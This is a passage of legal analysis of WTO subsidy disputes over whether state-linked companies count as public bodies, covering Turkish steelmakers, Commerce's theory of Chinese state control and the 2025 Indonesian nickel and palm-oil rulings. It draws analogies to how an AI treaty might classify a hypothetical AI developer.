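The Turkish dispute, DS523, concerned four sets of US duties on steel pipe and tube. Commerce found that two steelmakers in the Erdemir group, Erdemir and Isdemir, had sold hot-rolled steel too cheaply to the pipe makers. OYAK, the pension fund of the Turkish armed forces, held most of the votes in Erdemir through a wholly owned company, Ataer Holding.

USTR's *Appellant Submission of the United States of America* (2019) is one side's account of Commerce's evidence and presents it as favourably to Commerce as it can. Even so, OYAK plainly had unusually strong ties to the state. A 1961 statute, Law No. 205, created it as "an institution related to the Ministry of National Defense". Members of the armed forces must join and pay part of their salaries into it, and the Ministry of Finance collects unpaid dues as public debt, with a 10 per cent penalty. OYAK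 pays no corporate tax, and its property has the same privileges as state property.

Officers and officials also fill its governing bodies. Military commanders designate the 50 to 100 members of a Representative Assembly, who elect half of the 40-member General Assembly. By law, government officials hold 17 of the other 20 seats. The General Assembly elects the eight-person board. Three directors must be nominees of the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, and a committee that includes the defence and finance ministers selects another four.

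Commerce treated OYAK as the channel through which the Turkish government controlled the steelmakers, though it did not formally class OYAK as a public body. It also cited evidence about the steelmakers themselves. Of Erdemir's nine directors in 2012, three were independent, five came from Ataer or other OYAK companies, and one represented the Privatization Administration, a state agency. One of the board's two auditors was a finance ministry official. The Privatization Administration could also veto any decision to close, sell, merge or liquidate the steelmakers or to cut capacity at their plants.

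In December 2018 the panel found that Commerce had "failed to apply the correct legal standard" and had not adequately explained its findings on the two companies, as Eurometal's *WTO largely upholds Turkey's challenge of US pipe duties* reported. The panel's answers to the main pieces of evidence, as USTR quotes or summarises them, were these:

| Commerce's evidence | The panel's answer |
|---|---|
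| Officers and officials fill OYAK's governing bodies | This is a formal sign of control. Nothing suggested that they took decisions on the government's orders to pursue its economic policies. |
| OYAK has compulsory members, tax exemptions and privileged property | These do not establish governmental authority, and Turkish law also gives OYAK financial and administrative autonomy. |
| A Turkish research foundation concluded that the military was "clearly in control" of OYAK | Commerce had wrongly equated a military presence with control by the government. |
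| State officials serve as director and auditor at Erdemir | These are formal signs of control. |
| The Privatization Administration holds a veto | Commerce had no evidence that the agency had used it, or had tried to influence prices, production or finances, since the privatisation. |
| OYAK accepted conditions when it bought Erdemir in 2006 | Events at the time of the sale do not show how the steelmakers behaved in later years. |
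| Erdemir's annual reports match the government's economic programme | A company's own business strategy can coincide with government policy. |

The panel's distinction between the military and the government makes more sense for a pension fund than for the armed forces themselves, which are an organ of the state. An officer on OYAK's board may be looking after colleagues' retirement savings, as a trustee would, without taking orders from the defence ministry about steel. The presence of officers on a board therefore doesn't establish on whose behalf they act, and the same caution would apply to an AI company with defence ties.

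The conditions of the 2006 sale came closest to showing the government using its power. OYAK promised to expand flat-steel capacity by 3.5 million tonnes before 2009 and backed the promise with a $500 million bond. It also agreed to keep at least 95 per cent of Erdemir's workforce for two years. If Commerce had examined steel sales in 2007, it could have argued that Erdemir was then carrying out the government's industrial policy under a binding promise. But it relied on Erdemir's annual reports for 2012 and 2013, which cover years after those deadlines had passed.

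To win on the later years, Commerce would have needed similar evidence from that period. One blocked plant closure would have shown the agency using its veto. Correspondence about export customers or steel prices would have been stronger, because it would have connected the government to the behaviour that led to the duties. For OYAK, minutes showing that officers backed an investment because a ministry wanted it would have answered the panel's main objection.

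### Power to control and control in use

The United States appealed in January 2019, arguing that the panel had confused the test for a public body with the test for entrustment or direction. US lawyers reasoned that if an authority must prove that a government actually intervened in pricing or production, it must prove control over conduct. Because the entrustment test already requires that proof, they said, the term "public body" would add nothing.

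This overstates what the panel asked for. To prove entrustment or direction, an authority must connect the government to the particular sale. But here the panel was looking for any sign that, since 2006, the agency had used its veto or tried to influence the steelmakers' main decisions. One clear episode might have supported a finding that a steelmaker was a public body, and its other sales would then have counted too.

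Still, the lack of a recorded veto is weaker evidence than it seems, because managers who know that an agency will block a plant closure may never propose one. A rule that counts only recorded interventions would miss this form of control. In Erdemir's case, however, the veto covered closures, sales, mergers and cuts in capacity. It did not cover prices, and an agency's power to keep a steel mill open is little evidence of whether the mill sells its steel cheaply. USTR's claim that the steelmakers could not transfer their own resources without government approval goes well beyond what the veto covered.

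The panel had already questioned the United States about the difference between being able to control a company and actually controlling it. The United States had said the issue was whether OYAK was "capable of exercising" meaningful control over the steelmakers. In a question reproduced in USTR's *Responses of the United States to the Panel's Questions* (2018), the panel asked how this fitted with another US statement. On appeal, US lawyers openly defended the capability test. They relied on the Appellate Body's remark in the NMDC case about control that lets a government use a company's resources, and stressed the word "can". But in the same report the Appellate Body had faulted Commerce for not examining the extent to which India "exercised" control.

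The United States also objected that the panel had dismissed the evidence one piece at a time. In an earlier dispute over Korean memory chips, the Appellate Body had held that weak pieces of circumstantial evidence can support a conclusion when an investigating authority reads them together. The objection is fair, because the panel did work through the evidence item by item, but reading it together might not have changed the result. The 2011 ruling allows an investigating authority to infer governmental authority from many formal signs of control only if it also has evidence that the government uses that control. Commerce had plenty of formal signs, but its evidence of use was either several years old or, like the annual reports, open to an innocent explanation.

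The two sides also disagreed about whether Erdemir's commercial behavior mattered to its status. The panel held that Commerce had not seriously considered the evidence of that behavior. A Turkish pipe maker had told Commerce that Erdemir's prices were higher than its own, and Turkey had pointed out that Erdemir's shares traded publicly and that foreign institutions owned some of them. The United States answered that market prices matter in a separate step, when an authority asks whether the buyer benefited. If they also determined a company's status, it argued, a state company that usually sought profit could avoid scrutiny of its occasional cheap sales. That is a good reason not to let profit-seeking settle a company's status, but it is still relevant evidence, because a company that consistently turns down unprofitable requests from ministers is probably not under their control.

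An AI treaty would face the same choice of whether to count a government's power over a company or only its use of that power. Suppose a law lets the industry minister dismiss the chief executive of Tarnbrook, the hypothetical AI company, but no minister has ever threatened to do so. If the treaty counts the power itself, an inspector can classify Tarnbrook quickly by reading the law, but the classification may not reflect who actually runs the company. If the treaty requires the government to have used its power, the inspector needs board papers and ministerial correspondence, and Tarnbrook's status could change the first time a minister puts pressure on the company.

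Turkey filed its own appeal, dated 30 January 2019 (WTO, *Notification of an Other Appeal by Turkey*, 2019). The Appellate Body still had three members then, the minimum needed to hear a case, but it never decided this one. It has heard no appeal since 2019, according to *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024). The panel report on Erdemir and Isdemir therefore has no legal effect, and the United States has had no WTO obligation to act on it.

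Other importing countries can reach their own view in the meantime. The Turkish Steel Exporters' Association, which has an obvious interest in the answer, maintained that Canada had found in its own trade cases that Erdemir was a private company, according to Kallanish's *Turkey fires back at US trade cases, wants WTO appeal*. If so, Canada treated as private a steelmaker that the US treated as part of the Turkish state when imposing duties.

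## The second China dispute and the US theory of state control, 2012–2022

After the 2011 ruling in DS379, the US Department of Commerce could no longer call a Chinese supplier a public body just because the state owned most of it. Commerce responded with a theory about the whole Chinese economy, arguing that the government has a constitutional duty to keep the state sector dominant and uses the companies it controls to carry out that duty. China challenged the theory in DS437 and lost on that point, although it won much of the rest of the case. The DS437 rulings also established that all of a public body's sales count as the state's, not only those connected with its public role.

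### Seventeen products and a presumption

China opened DS437 in May 2012 over US countervailing duties on 17 products, including solar panels, wind towers, citric acid, steel sinks, lawn groomers and several kinds of steel pipe. In 12 of the investigations, Commerce had classed state-owned suppliers of materials such as steel as public bodies under its "Kitchen Shelving policy", named after one of the products. The policy was to presume that any company with majority government ownership was a public body unless somebody proved otherwise.

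In July 2014, the original panel ruled against the United States in all 12 investigations because Commerce had relied solely on the government's ownership or control of the suppliers, according to the WTO Appellate Body. The panel also found that the presumption broke the SCM Agreement, whatever the facts of a particular case. But it rejected China's argument that a public body must have the power to regulate or control others. The Appellate Body rejected the same argument a few months later, when India made it about its mining company NMDC.

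Neither government appealed the findings on public bodies. The United States had until 1 April 2016 to comply. Commerce dropped the presumption, reopened the 12 investigations and kept the duties in place while it looked for better evidence.

### Five answers and seven silences

On 1 May 2015 Commerce sent the Chinese government a questionnaire for each of the 12 investigations. The general part covered industrial plans, the government's reasons for holding shares, and whether suppliers needed official approval for mergers or new capacity. An appendix covered each supplier. For a company with majority state ownership, Commerce asked only for its name, its articles of incorporation and the records of its capital. For other companies it asked for much more, including who held the votes, who sat on the board and who made the main decisions.

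China answered in five investigations, covering pressure pipe, line pipe, oil-well pipe, kitchen shelving and steel cylinders. It said that the government held shares to maintain a "socialist market economy" and to earn a return on public resources, and that its industrial plans were a framework and did not take effect by themselves. It also said that neither the government nor the Communist Party set targets for prices or output, and that the Party played no part in choosing senior managers. China did not answer in the other seven investigations, which included solar panels, aluminium extrusions and drill pipe.

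Commerce filled the gaps with facts available, and it drew most of them from a general study of China that it had already written.

| Suppliers | Company-level information Commerce had | Basis for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers in the seven unanswered investigations | None from the Chinese government's questionnaire response | Facts available, taken from the general study |
| Majority state-owned suppliers in the five answered investigations | Names, articles of incorporation and capital records | State ownership, combined with the study's conclusion about all such companies in China |
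| Suppliers with a minority state stake in the five answered investigations | Some company documents, but incomplete answers on owners and managers | Facts available, taken from the general study |

Commerce classed all of these suppliers as public bodies. In the seven investigations where China gave no answers, Commerce said China's silence justified "an adverse inference", meaning that it could choose from the available evidence in a way that went against China. In the other five, China's answers did not change the result for any supplier, so the Chinese government had little to gain from cooperating.

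DS437 did not settle how far an authority may go in using "facts available" to fill gaps in the evidence. In the original case, China complained that Commerce had used the rule without relying on facts in its files. The panel rejected the complaint, and the Appellate Body reversed that finding but could not complete the analysis. Because the rule fills gaps in the evidence, an authority still needs some facts to support its conclusion. Commerce had the general study, which made its position much stronger than if it had treated China's silence as proof.

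An AI treaty would also need a rule for missing information, but copying Commerce's adverse inference could backfire. Under the subsidy rules, being a public body is usually bad for the company, so assuming public status discourages secrecy. If a treaty exempted state developers, the same assumption would let a government shield a laboratory by refusing to answer questions about it. In that case, inspectors should presume that the laboratory is private, and therefore bound by the treaty, until the government proves otherwise.

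### The Public Bodies Memorandum

Commerce finished the general study on 18 May 2012, while trying to comply with the DS379 ruling, and reused it three years later in the DS437 investigations. The main document is the Public Bodies Memorandum, and a companion memorandum covers the Communist Party. USTR's *Appellee Submission of the United States of America* (2018) puts Commerce's analysis at more than 90 pages and the supporting evidence at more than 3,100 pages.

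Commerce began with the 2011 ruling's remark that ordinary practice in a country can help show which functions are governmental there. It then looked for a relevant function in Chinese law. Under Article 7 of China's Constitution, the state-owned economy is "the leading force in the national economy", and the state must ensure its growth. Article 6 requires public ownership to remain dominant, and under Article 11 the private sector complements the public one. Commerce also cited the Party's own constitution and Chinese laws on property, companies and state assets.

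Commerce concluded from these texts that the Chinese government has a duty to uphold the socialist market economy, which includes keeping the state sector in a leading role. Officials who steer the economy towards that goal therefore perform a governmental function in China, even if officials in most other countries have no such task.

Commerce then had to show that state companies took part in this work. It used the term "state-invested enterprise" for a company with a state stake of any size and defined meaningful control as control "related to the possession or exercise of governmental authority and governmental functions". The Memorandum lists seven signs of such control.

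| Sign of control | What Commerce described |
|---|---|
| Benefits for state-invested companies | Easier access to capital, priority for raw materials and electricity, lower taxes, and grants |
| Incentives and demands tied to policy goals | Five-year plans, industry plans, and a law requiring investments by state-invested companies to follow industrial policy |
| State ownership levels | The government kept its shareholdings at levels that preserved its control over the state sector |
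| Management of competition | Officials forced mergers and protected large state companies from private rivals |
| Supervision by the state-assets commission, SASAC | SASAC supervised investment and checked that companies' strategies fitted national plans |
| Control of appointments | Officials moved senior managers between competing companies and between companies and government |
| Party groups and committees in companies | Party leaders in state-controlled companies had to take part in major decisions on staff, investment and strategy |

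This was much better evidence than Commerce had offered about NMDC or the Turkish steelmaker Erdemir. A power to appoint managers shows only that a government could control a company, but moving managers between rival companies or forcing two companies to merge is an exercise of control. Commerce also quoted the OECD, which had reported in 2010 that the Party's personnel department appointed almost half the chairpersons of centrally owned companies.

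The weakness of Commerce's argument is that most of the evidence describes the Chinese system, not the companies that sold the steel. A forced merger between two airlines, for example, is evidence of how the government behaves but tells us little about a mill that makes steel strip. The governmental function in Commerce's test is also extremely broad. A state-owned mill helps keep the state sector large by staying in business, so the test comes close to being a test of whether the state owns the mill.

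Commerce denied that it had gone back to its old approach, saying that its conclusion rested on Chinese institutions and "not upon ownership level alone". This reasoning does differ from the Kitchen Shelving policy, since it would not apply to a state-owned company in, for instance, Norway. Within China, however, a majority state shareholding was again enough to decide a company's status.

### The Communist Party as part of the government

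Commerce wrote the companion memorandum because much of its evidence concerned the Party, which is formally separate from the Chinese state. If the Party were a private organization, its power over a company's managers would not show that the government controlled the company.

Commerce found that Party and state structures in China largely mirror each other. The Party makes policy, the state carries it out, and the Party supervises the work through small leadership groups, committees and reporting requirements. Its most powerful tool is the *nomenklatura*, a list of posts that the Party fills. Commerce concluded that the Party and the state apparatus together make up China's "government", though only for the purposes of US countervailing-duty law.

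This conclusion matters most for companies in which the state owns few or no shares. The Party's constitution requires any organization with at least three Party members, including a private company, to set up a Party unit. Commerce cited a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that private companies had 178,000 of these units in 2006, almost 80 per cent more than in 2002.

But a rule that covers most sizeable companies cannot separate public companies from private ones. The banking law in DS379 had the same limitation. Commerce accepted that the Party's influence varied from one company to another. An investigator classifying a private company by its Party unit would need to know whether the unit had, for example, blocked an appointment or changed an investment plan.

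### Three classes of company

Commerce used its findings to sort Chinese companies into three classes:

- **Full or controlling state ownership.** Commerce treats every such company as a public body. It does not look for further evidence that the government controls the particular company.
- **Significant state ownership, combined with coverage by certain industrial plans.** Such a company may be a public body, depending on the case. Commerce looks at whether the plans use companies to carry out government functions, whether officials sit on the board or in management, and what the Party committee does.
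- **Little or no formal state ownership.** Such a company may be a public body if the government meaningfully controls it. Relevant signs include a strong Party or state presence on the board, or continuing ties to the government after a privatization.

The last class could include Tarnbrook, the hypothetical AI company, in the years when the state had sold its shares but the industry minister chose its chief executive and decided which models it trained. Commerce would have a good case because it could point to the minister's decisions for this particular company. Its case would be much weaker against a company with a small state stake and no record of official interference, even if a national AI plan covered the whole industry.

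The case-by-case part of the scheme had little effect in DS437, because China gave incomplete answers about the suppliers with minority state stakes and Commerce classed them all as public bodies on facts available. A government that wants to show one of its companies is independent would have to hand over the documents that prove it.

### The compliance panel's review

China challenged the revised findings before a compliance panel, which ruled for the United States on public bodies in its March 2018 report. The panel's formal conclusion covers 11 of the 12 investigations, leaving out drill pipe, although its reasoning deals with all 12.

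The panel thought Commerce had gathered relevant evidence and that the questionnaires could add company-specific facts to the general study. It declined to judge the function of upholding the socialist market economy in the abstract. China argued that Commerce had broken the Agreement by not examining the suppliers individually and by ignoring evidence that favoured them. The panel did not accept this argument, and it rejected part of it because China relied on a legal test that the panel did not share.

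China also challenged the Public Bodies Memorandum itself, because Commerce could use it against any Chinese company in future. The panel agreed that the Memorandum was a general rule for future cases, but found that it left Commerce free to consider other evidence and gave respondents a chance to correct the facts. On paper, that distinguishes it from a presumption, but Commerce never departed from the Memorandum in the 12 investigations.

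Nine months later, another panel ruled against Commerce on the steelmaker Erdemir because Commerce had no evidence that a Turkish agency had used its veto over the company. The two rulings are hard to reconcile fully. Commerce had far more evidence of Chinese officials using their powers, but that evidence was about companies in general, while the Turkish evidence was about Erdemir itself. The panels seem to have ruled differently because Commerce had identified a governmental function for the Chinese companies and tied the government's control to it.

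### Must the sale itself serve a governmental function?

Both governments appealed. China mainly argued that Commerce had never connected the function it identified with the sales it was investigating. In China's view, a company might help to uphold the socialist market economy in some general sense without its sales of steel to a pipe maker having anything to do with that. China wanted authorities to show a "clear logical connection" between the governmental function and the particular sale or loan.

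China argued that the inquiry is meant to decide whether conduct belongs to the state, so it makes no sense to attribute a sale unrelated to a company's public authority. It cited the International Law Commission's Article 5, which attributes an entity's acts to the state only when the entity is acting in its governmental capacity. It also relied on the Appellate Body's finding in DS379 that the Chinese government controlled the banks "in the exercise of their functions", which China took to mean when they made loans. Finally, China pointed out that the United States had itself tied governmental functions to the listed kinds of financial contribution when it argued the Indian case.

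US lawyers answered with a hypothetical Committee for Public Health. A statute creates the committee, gives it public money and authorises it to deal with urgent health problems, and the health minister appoints its members. It then sells cheap iron ore to a steelmaker. USTR argued that the sale must count as a financial contribution, just as it would if the health ministry sold the ore. China's reading would let a public body escape the subsidy rules by doing something outside its normal job.

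China replied that public health authority was "simply not pertinent" to iron ore. This answer is coherent if the aim is to attribute individual acts, as it is under the Commission's articles. It is much less convincing under the SCM Agreement, where the term "government" covers both governments and public bodies, and a ministry's reasons for selling ore don't matter.

The United States also relied on the wording of the 2011 test, under which a public body "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". It argued that if any one of these is enough, an entity can qualify without using that authority in a particular sale. It added that Commerce had shown the connection China wanted, so the findings would stand even under China's test.

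Most of the other participating governments agreed with the United States on this question, though for different reasons. Australia warned that authorities would have to link every transaction to a governmental function, which would be impractical. Japan wanted to ask whether an entity's structure allowed it to act on non-commercial grounds, because a company that can ignore the market probably has state backing.

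The European Union saw no error in the panel's reading but added that an entity with two clearly separate and independent lines of activity might be a public body in one and not in the other. Tarnbrook fits this description when its testing division certifies AI systems for hospitals and its other division trains models and sells computing time.

### The 2019 ruling: the entity, not the act

On 16 July 2019, the Appellate Body rejected China's reading. It held that whether an entity is a public body depends on the entity's core characteristics and its relationship with the government. Once an authority has established that an entity is a public body, "all conduct" of that entity is attributable to the state.

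The entity's conduct still matters as evidence. Years of cheap steel sales to industries the government favours may help show a company's role, especially if the sales are systematic. But an authority need not connect each sale to a governmental function. The Appellate Body thought China's test resembled the one for entrustment or direction, and that using it for public bodies would have blurred the distinction between the two routes.

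The Appellate Body also disagreed with China about the banks in DS379. Besides lending, Commerce's evidence had covered characteristics of the banks as institutions, including the government's appointment of their chief executives and their weak risk management. The Appellate Body had also never required proof that the government controlled each sale by the steel, rubber and petrochemical suppliers in that case.

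The ruling is simple for importers to apply once they have settled a company's status, but a mistake about that status affects how they treat everything the company does. The European Union's exception would have limited the effect of such a mistake. The Appellate Body did not adopt it, and its words about all conduct leave little room for it. If an AI treaty followed the ruling, Tarnbrook's power to certify hospital systems could make the whole company a state developer, including the division that trains models. Drafters who wanted a different result would have to write the exception into the treaty.

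At the hearing, the United States asked the Appellate Body to define a public body as any entity that a government meaningfully controls, so that the entity's transfers are transfers of public resources. The Appellate Body refused, as it had in the Indian case, because this would make one type of evidence the definition.

The Appellate Body's ruling is narrow because of how China framed its appeal. China asked it to examine Commerce's use of "meaningful control", its reliance on ownership and its treatment of the evidence only if it first accepted China's legal test. The Appellate Body did not accept that test, so it never reached those questions. It also left the panel's conclusion on the Public Bodies Memorandum in place without reviewing it further. One panel has therefore approved Commerce's theory, but the Appellate Body has endorsed only the legal point that a sale need not itself be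 governmental.

### One member's case for ability to control

One of the three members who heard the appeal agreed that China should lose on the public body issue but objected to the 2011 definition, calling it the "original mistake". The unnamed member argued that later rulings had repeated the definition while adding criteria that undermined it. The member considered possessing, exercising or being vested with governmental authority one way to identify a public body, but not one that should be essential in every case.

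The member would have let authorities treat an entity as public if the government had "the ability to control" it, or its conduct, to transfer something of value. According to the WTO Appellate Body report, the member reasoned that the Agreement attributes a transfer to a government when its relationship with the entity is close enough, and that this relationship takes different forms in different countries. The member thought authorities should have room to decide if they are objective, explain their decisions and have sufficient evidence.

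This proposal would have changed the results of the earlier disputes. Commerce could probably have shown that the Indian government could control NMDC. It would also have had a better case on Erdemir, although a veto over plant closures does not obviously give a government the power to make the company sell cheap steel.

The proposal has the same attractions as the capability test that US lawyers defended in the Turkish dispute. Investigators could often work from public documents, and they would not miss control that a government never needs to use openly.

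But almost any government can control almost any company by passing a law, and many can requisition goods or direct production in an emergency. The member's emphasis on the relationship between the entity and the government suggests that such general powers would not be enough, but the proposed wording does not exclude them. An AI treaty that used this wording would need an exclusion for genuine regulation, like the one in the OECD's guidelines on SOEs.

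The separate opinion did not change the law, but it gave the United States support from inside the Appellate Body for the view of public bodies it had been advancing since DS379. The member who wrote it asked future litigants and panels to weigh separate opinions together with past Appellate Body reports, "without regarding either as necessarily determinative". IELP Blog's *Separate Opinion in Today's Appellate Body Report*, published the same day, doubted that anyone could make the role of precedent much clearer and thought that courts had to muddle through.

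### The defeats on price and specificity

Commerce's success on public bodies was not enough, because it also had to prove benefit and specificity. The Appellate Body upheld findings against the United States on both, though only by a majority on benefit.

To measure the benefit, Commerce compared what the buyers had paid with prices from outside China instead of Chinese prices, which it considered distorted by government intervention. China argued that an authority may use outside prices only when the government effectively sets the domestic price. The Appellate Body rejected that limit and accepted that other kinds of intervention can also distort prices.

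Commerce still lost in the four investigations at issue, which covered oil-well pipe, line pipe, pressure pipe and solar panels. It had described the government's heavy involvement in the steel sector but had not adequately explained how this distorted the prices of the particular materials. In the three pipe investigations, it had also failed to consider pricing data from Mysteel, a Chinese supplier of steel-market information. The member who wrote separately dissented on this point and thought Commerce's qualitative analysis had been sufficient.

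The United States lost on specificity in 11 investigations. Commerce had argued that only a limited number of enterprises used the subsidy programmes. But the programmes were unwritten, and Commerce's evidence was repeated sales of cheap materials. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that repeated sales do not by themselves prove a plan or scheme to subsidise.

Broad evidence about how China runs its economy was enough to establish that the suppliers were public bodies, partly because that test concerns a country's institutions. But evidence about the whole steel sector could not answer the price question, which is about a particular material in a particular market. Under an AI treaty, a study of a country's institutions might similarly help to classify a laboratory, though it would reveal little about what the laboratory had trained or how dangerous the resulting model was.

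### What the $645 million award rests on

China then sought permission to retaliate. WTO rules limit retaliation to the harm caused by the uncorrected breaches, and in January 2022 an arbitrator put that harm at about $645 million a year. China could then impose trade restrictions on the United States up to that amount.

The award rests mainly on breaches in price comparisons and specificity, not on Commerce's theory of state control, because China had lost its challenge to the revised public-body findings. China had won on public bodies for six older decisions that predated Commerce's new reasoning or did not use it: the original solar-panel determination, three reviews of the kitchen-shelving duties, and the first reviews of the duties on oil-well pipe and aluminium extrusions. But the compliance panel had also found a specificity breach in all six, so each would have been unlawful even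 if Commerce had classified the suppliers correctly.

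## The 2025 Indonesian rulings on classifying a whole industry

In DS437, the US Department of Commerce used a general study of the Chinese economy to classify the state-owned companies that supplied materials. The European Commission went further with Indonesia, declaring every company that mined nickel ore there a public body, whoever owned it, because the same laws governed them all. As a fallback, it found that the government had directed the private miners to sell ore cheaply, and it made a similar finding about Indonesian palm-oil producers. WTO panels rejected all three findings in 2025. One of the panels also rejected the Commission's treatment of Chinese state finance as an Indonesian subsidy.

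### Six companies out of more than 290

The nickel dispute, DS616, concerned cold-rolled stainless steel. In March 2022 the European Commission set a countervailing duty of 21.4 per cent on the IRNC Group, an Indonesian producer with Chinese parent companies. According to the panel report, the WTO's *European Union* (2025), cheap nickel ore accounted for 9.64 percentage points of the duty and Chinese finance for 7.92.

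Indonesia told the Commission that more than 290 companies mined nickel ore. The Commission asked the Indonesian government to pass a questionnaire to the main suppliers of ore and other materials, and eight companies answered. The Commission complained that the government and the miners had withheld evidence on ownership and decision-making, so it used facts available and its own research. It looked at who owned six of the miners and who managed three of them. It concluded that state-owned companies had produced more than 27 per cent of Indonesia's ore in 2020 and thought the true share was probably higher.

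A 27 per cent share was not enough to classify the whole industry as public, so the Commission turned to Indonesian mining law. It identified five sets of rules that it said bound all miners, and concluded that the miners performed governmental functions by following them.

Indonesia objected that the Commission had applied findings about a few companies to the whole industry. Six companies made up a little over 2 per cent of the industry, and three made up about 1 per cent. The European Union answered that it needed company-by-company evidence only on ownership and management, since the mining rules applied equally to every miner. It argued that evidence of ownership is "not even necessary at all" where a government controls companies through regulation. On this view, an authority could classify an industry as public even if private investors owned every company in it.

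The EU's lawyers also wrote that, by calculating the 27 per cent share, the Commission had acknowledged that the remaining miners "were not public bodies and hence privately owned". This is hard to reconcile with the finding they were defending, that all the miners were public bodies.

### Why regulation did not make the miners public bodies

Indonesia and the EU both accepted the 2011 test of governmental authority. The panel followed the 2019 ruling in DS437 that the inquiry concerns the entity, not the particular sale. It then concluded, more explicitly than earlier reports had, that evidence about a company's conduct can never establish public-body status alone, even if it shows that the government controls that conduct.

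The panel wanted to preserve the separate route for private bodies. If control over conduct were enough, any private company that a government ordered to act, or that merely carried out a government policy, could become a public body without proof of entrustment or direction. The panel cited the observation in an earlier report on Korean shipbuilding that a private philanthropist does not become a public body by pursuing public policy goals.

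Under the panel's ruling, an authority may classify all the companies in a sector together if it shows that they share core characteristics and a similar relationship with the government. The panel had in mind matters such as who owns and runs the companies and who makes their decisions. It found nothing about such matters in the Commission's analysis of the five sets of rules.

| Rule | What it required | The panel's answer |
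|---|---|---|
| Domestic processing | Miners had to process or refine their ore in Indonesia | This concerned the miners' activities |
| Export restrictions | Miners could export no nickel ore at all from January 2020 | This also concerned their activities |
| Annual work plans and budgets | Miners needed official approval before they could mine or sell | This showed, at most, control over production and sales |
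| Divestment | Foreign-owned miners had to sell shares until Indonesians held at least 51 per cent, with the state and state companies having first refusal | The rule did not apply to all miners, and the Commission had not said how many were foreign-owned |
| Pricing | A government formula kept the price of ore below world prices | This showed control over pricing |

The Commission had also noted that Indonesia formally recognised three miners as "national vital objects", which gave them priority for police protection. The panel could not see how police protection for three companies showed that the entire industry held governmental authority.

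The EU replied that the rules did show who made the decisions, because the government decided and the miners implemented. The panel disagreed, saying that the rules showed the government controlling the miners' activities but did not show it taking part in their ownership, governance or management.

The distinction is less clear than the panel suggested. A ministry that must approve a company's annual budget before the company can dig is doing something a controlling shareholder would do. But regulators in many countries approve the prices private electricity companies charge, and few people would say those companies belong to the state.

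The EU's best precedent was the 2011 finding on Chinese banks, which relied partly on China's banking law. The panel pointed out that the US Commerce Department also had evidence of state ownership and appointments in that case. The law helped to show what the banks did, but the Indonesian case had no equivalent evidence of state ownership or appointments at the companies.

The same difference helps to explain why Commerce's general study of China survived in DS437. That study covered appointments and shareholdings as well as industrial plans, and Commerce applied it to suppliers in which the state held shares. The European Commission made no finding, even on facts available, about who owned or ran the miners it had not examined. If it had, the case might have been closer, although a government's silence about a few companies is weak evidence about hundreds of others.

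The panel ruled only on the claim that all the miners were public bodies. It did not decide whether any particular miner was one, including Antam, whose ownership and management the Commission had examined.

On the panel's reasoning, AI developers would not become state bodies just because their government approved every large training run, regulated their prices and banned the export of model weights. If an AI treaty followed this reasoning, a government could not use heavy regulation to free its whole industry from treaty duties under an owner-based exemption, and its rivals could not cite that regulation to treat every developer in the country as part of the state.

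### Whether the government had directed the private miners

The Commission said that even if the private miners were not public bodies, Indonesia had entrusted or directed them to supply cheap ore to stainless-steel producers. The export ban kept the ore in the country, the processing rule sent it to Indonesian smelters and the pricing formula kept it cheap. The Commission said this put miners in an "economically irrational situation".

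This argument is strong economically. A miner that cannot export has fewer buyers and will probably get a lower price, and the steelmakers gain what the miner loses. But to prove entrustment or direction, an authority must show a "demonstrable link" between what the government did and what the company did. Export restrictions usually increase domestic supply, so if a change in market conditions were enough, almost any such restriction would count as a government sale.

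The panel therefore looked at what Indonesian law required of the miners. They had to refine their ore in Indonesia, but they could do this in several ways:

- refine it in a smelter of their own, without any further licence;
- build a smelter jointly with other companies;
- sell the ore to an independent smelter;
- sell it to a steelmaker that had its own smelter, as IRNC did.

Only the last option required a sale to a steelmaker. Companies could also refine the ore into other products, such as nickel pig iron and nickel matte, and export them. One miner, Vale, used all its ore to make nickel matte, which it could export. Some steelmakers did not buy ore. Jindal Stainless Indonesia, for example, started from steel coils.

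The EU argued that the miners' options were irrelevant because an authority must examine the government's actions, not companies' reactions to them. The panel agreed with the principle but thought the EU had misapplied it. A miner's choice of option was a reaction, but the range of options the law allowed was part of the government's actions. The penalties were consistent with this reading because they did not apply to a miner that refined its own ore instead of selling it to a steelmaker.

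The Commission had also said that stainless steel was the main use for nickel ore, which, if true, would have suggested that the rules were meant for the steel industry. When the panel asked for evidence, the EU pointed to the complaint from European steelmakers that had started the investigation, but many of the passages it cited were about nickel use worldwide, not ore in Indonesia. The EU added that Indonesia had gone from importing stainless steel to being the world's largest exporter, while the number of smelters there had grown more than twentyfold. The panel accepted that Indonesia's rules might have encouraged this growth but considered the growth an effect of the rules, not proof that the government had ordered anyone to supply steelmakers.

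The panel's reasoning is weakest on whether miners could actually use the options open to them. A smelter is expensive, so a small miner may be legally free to build one but unable to afford it. The panel recognised this problem and faulted the Commission for never examining whether each option was viable. It also accepted that a government can direct a company while leaving it some discretion. The Commission might therefore have succeeded if it had shown that most miners could not refine their own ore and had no realistic buyers except steelmakers.

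The panel did not review the pricing formula, reasoning that a miner that refined its own ore made no sale to which a regulated price could apply. That is true, but the reasoning does not cover miners that had to sell their ore at the regulated price. Investigators who looked only at those sales would have had a stronger case that the government kept the price low, though they would still have needed to show that the government caused the miners to sell to steelmakers.

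Suppose a law bans AI developers from selling computing time abroad, and Tarnbrook, the hypothetical AI company, then sells more of it to domestic drone makers at a discount. Under the panel's reasoning, the discount would not be a state act, because the law does not require Tarnbrook to supply drone makers and the company could use the computers to train its own models instead. The discount would be a state act if the industry minister ordered Tarnbrook to supply the drone makers.

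### Palm-oil producers and the biodiesel duties

The Commission had already lost a similar argument in DS618, a dispute over EU duties on Indonesian biodiesel. A panel of three former Appellate Body members reported on 22 August 2025. The Commission claimed that the Indonesian government had arranged for biodiesel producers to get crude palm oil, their raw material, too cheaply.

According to Kanth's *Indonesia secures largely favourable WTO ruling in biodiesel trade dispute* (2025), the Commission argued that Indonesia's export taxes and levies made selling abroad less attractive and that the government effectively set the domestic price. The evidence for this price-setting included the role of PTPN, a state-owned palm-oil group. The Commission argued that together these measures induced private producers to sell at home for less than the oil was worth, and that the government had therefore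 entrusted or directed them to supply the biodiesel makers.

The panel found that this conclusion violated the SCM Agreement. It also rejected the Commission's attempt to treat the same measures as income or price support, which can count as a subsidy under the Agreement without a financial contribution. Finally, it rejected part of the Commission's injury analysis, including the conclusion that the imports threatened EU producers.

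The palm-oil producers had at least one option that the nickel miners lacked, since they could sell abroad if they paid the export tax. If a ban on exporting nickel ore did not amount to an order to supply steelmakers, it would be odd for a tax on exporting palm oil to amount to an order to supply biodiesel makers.

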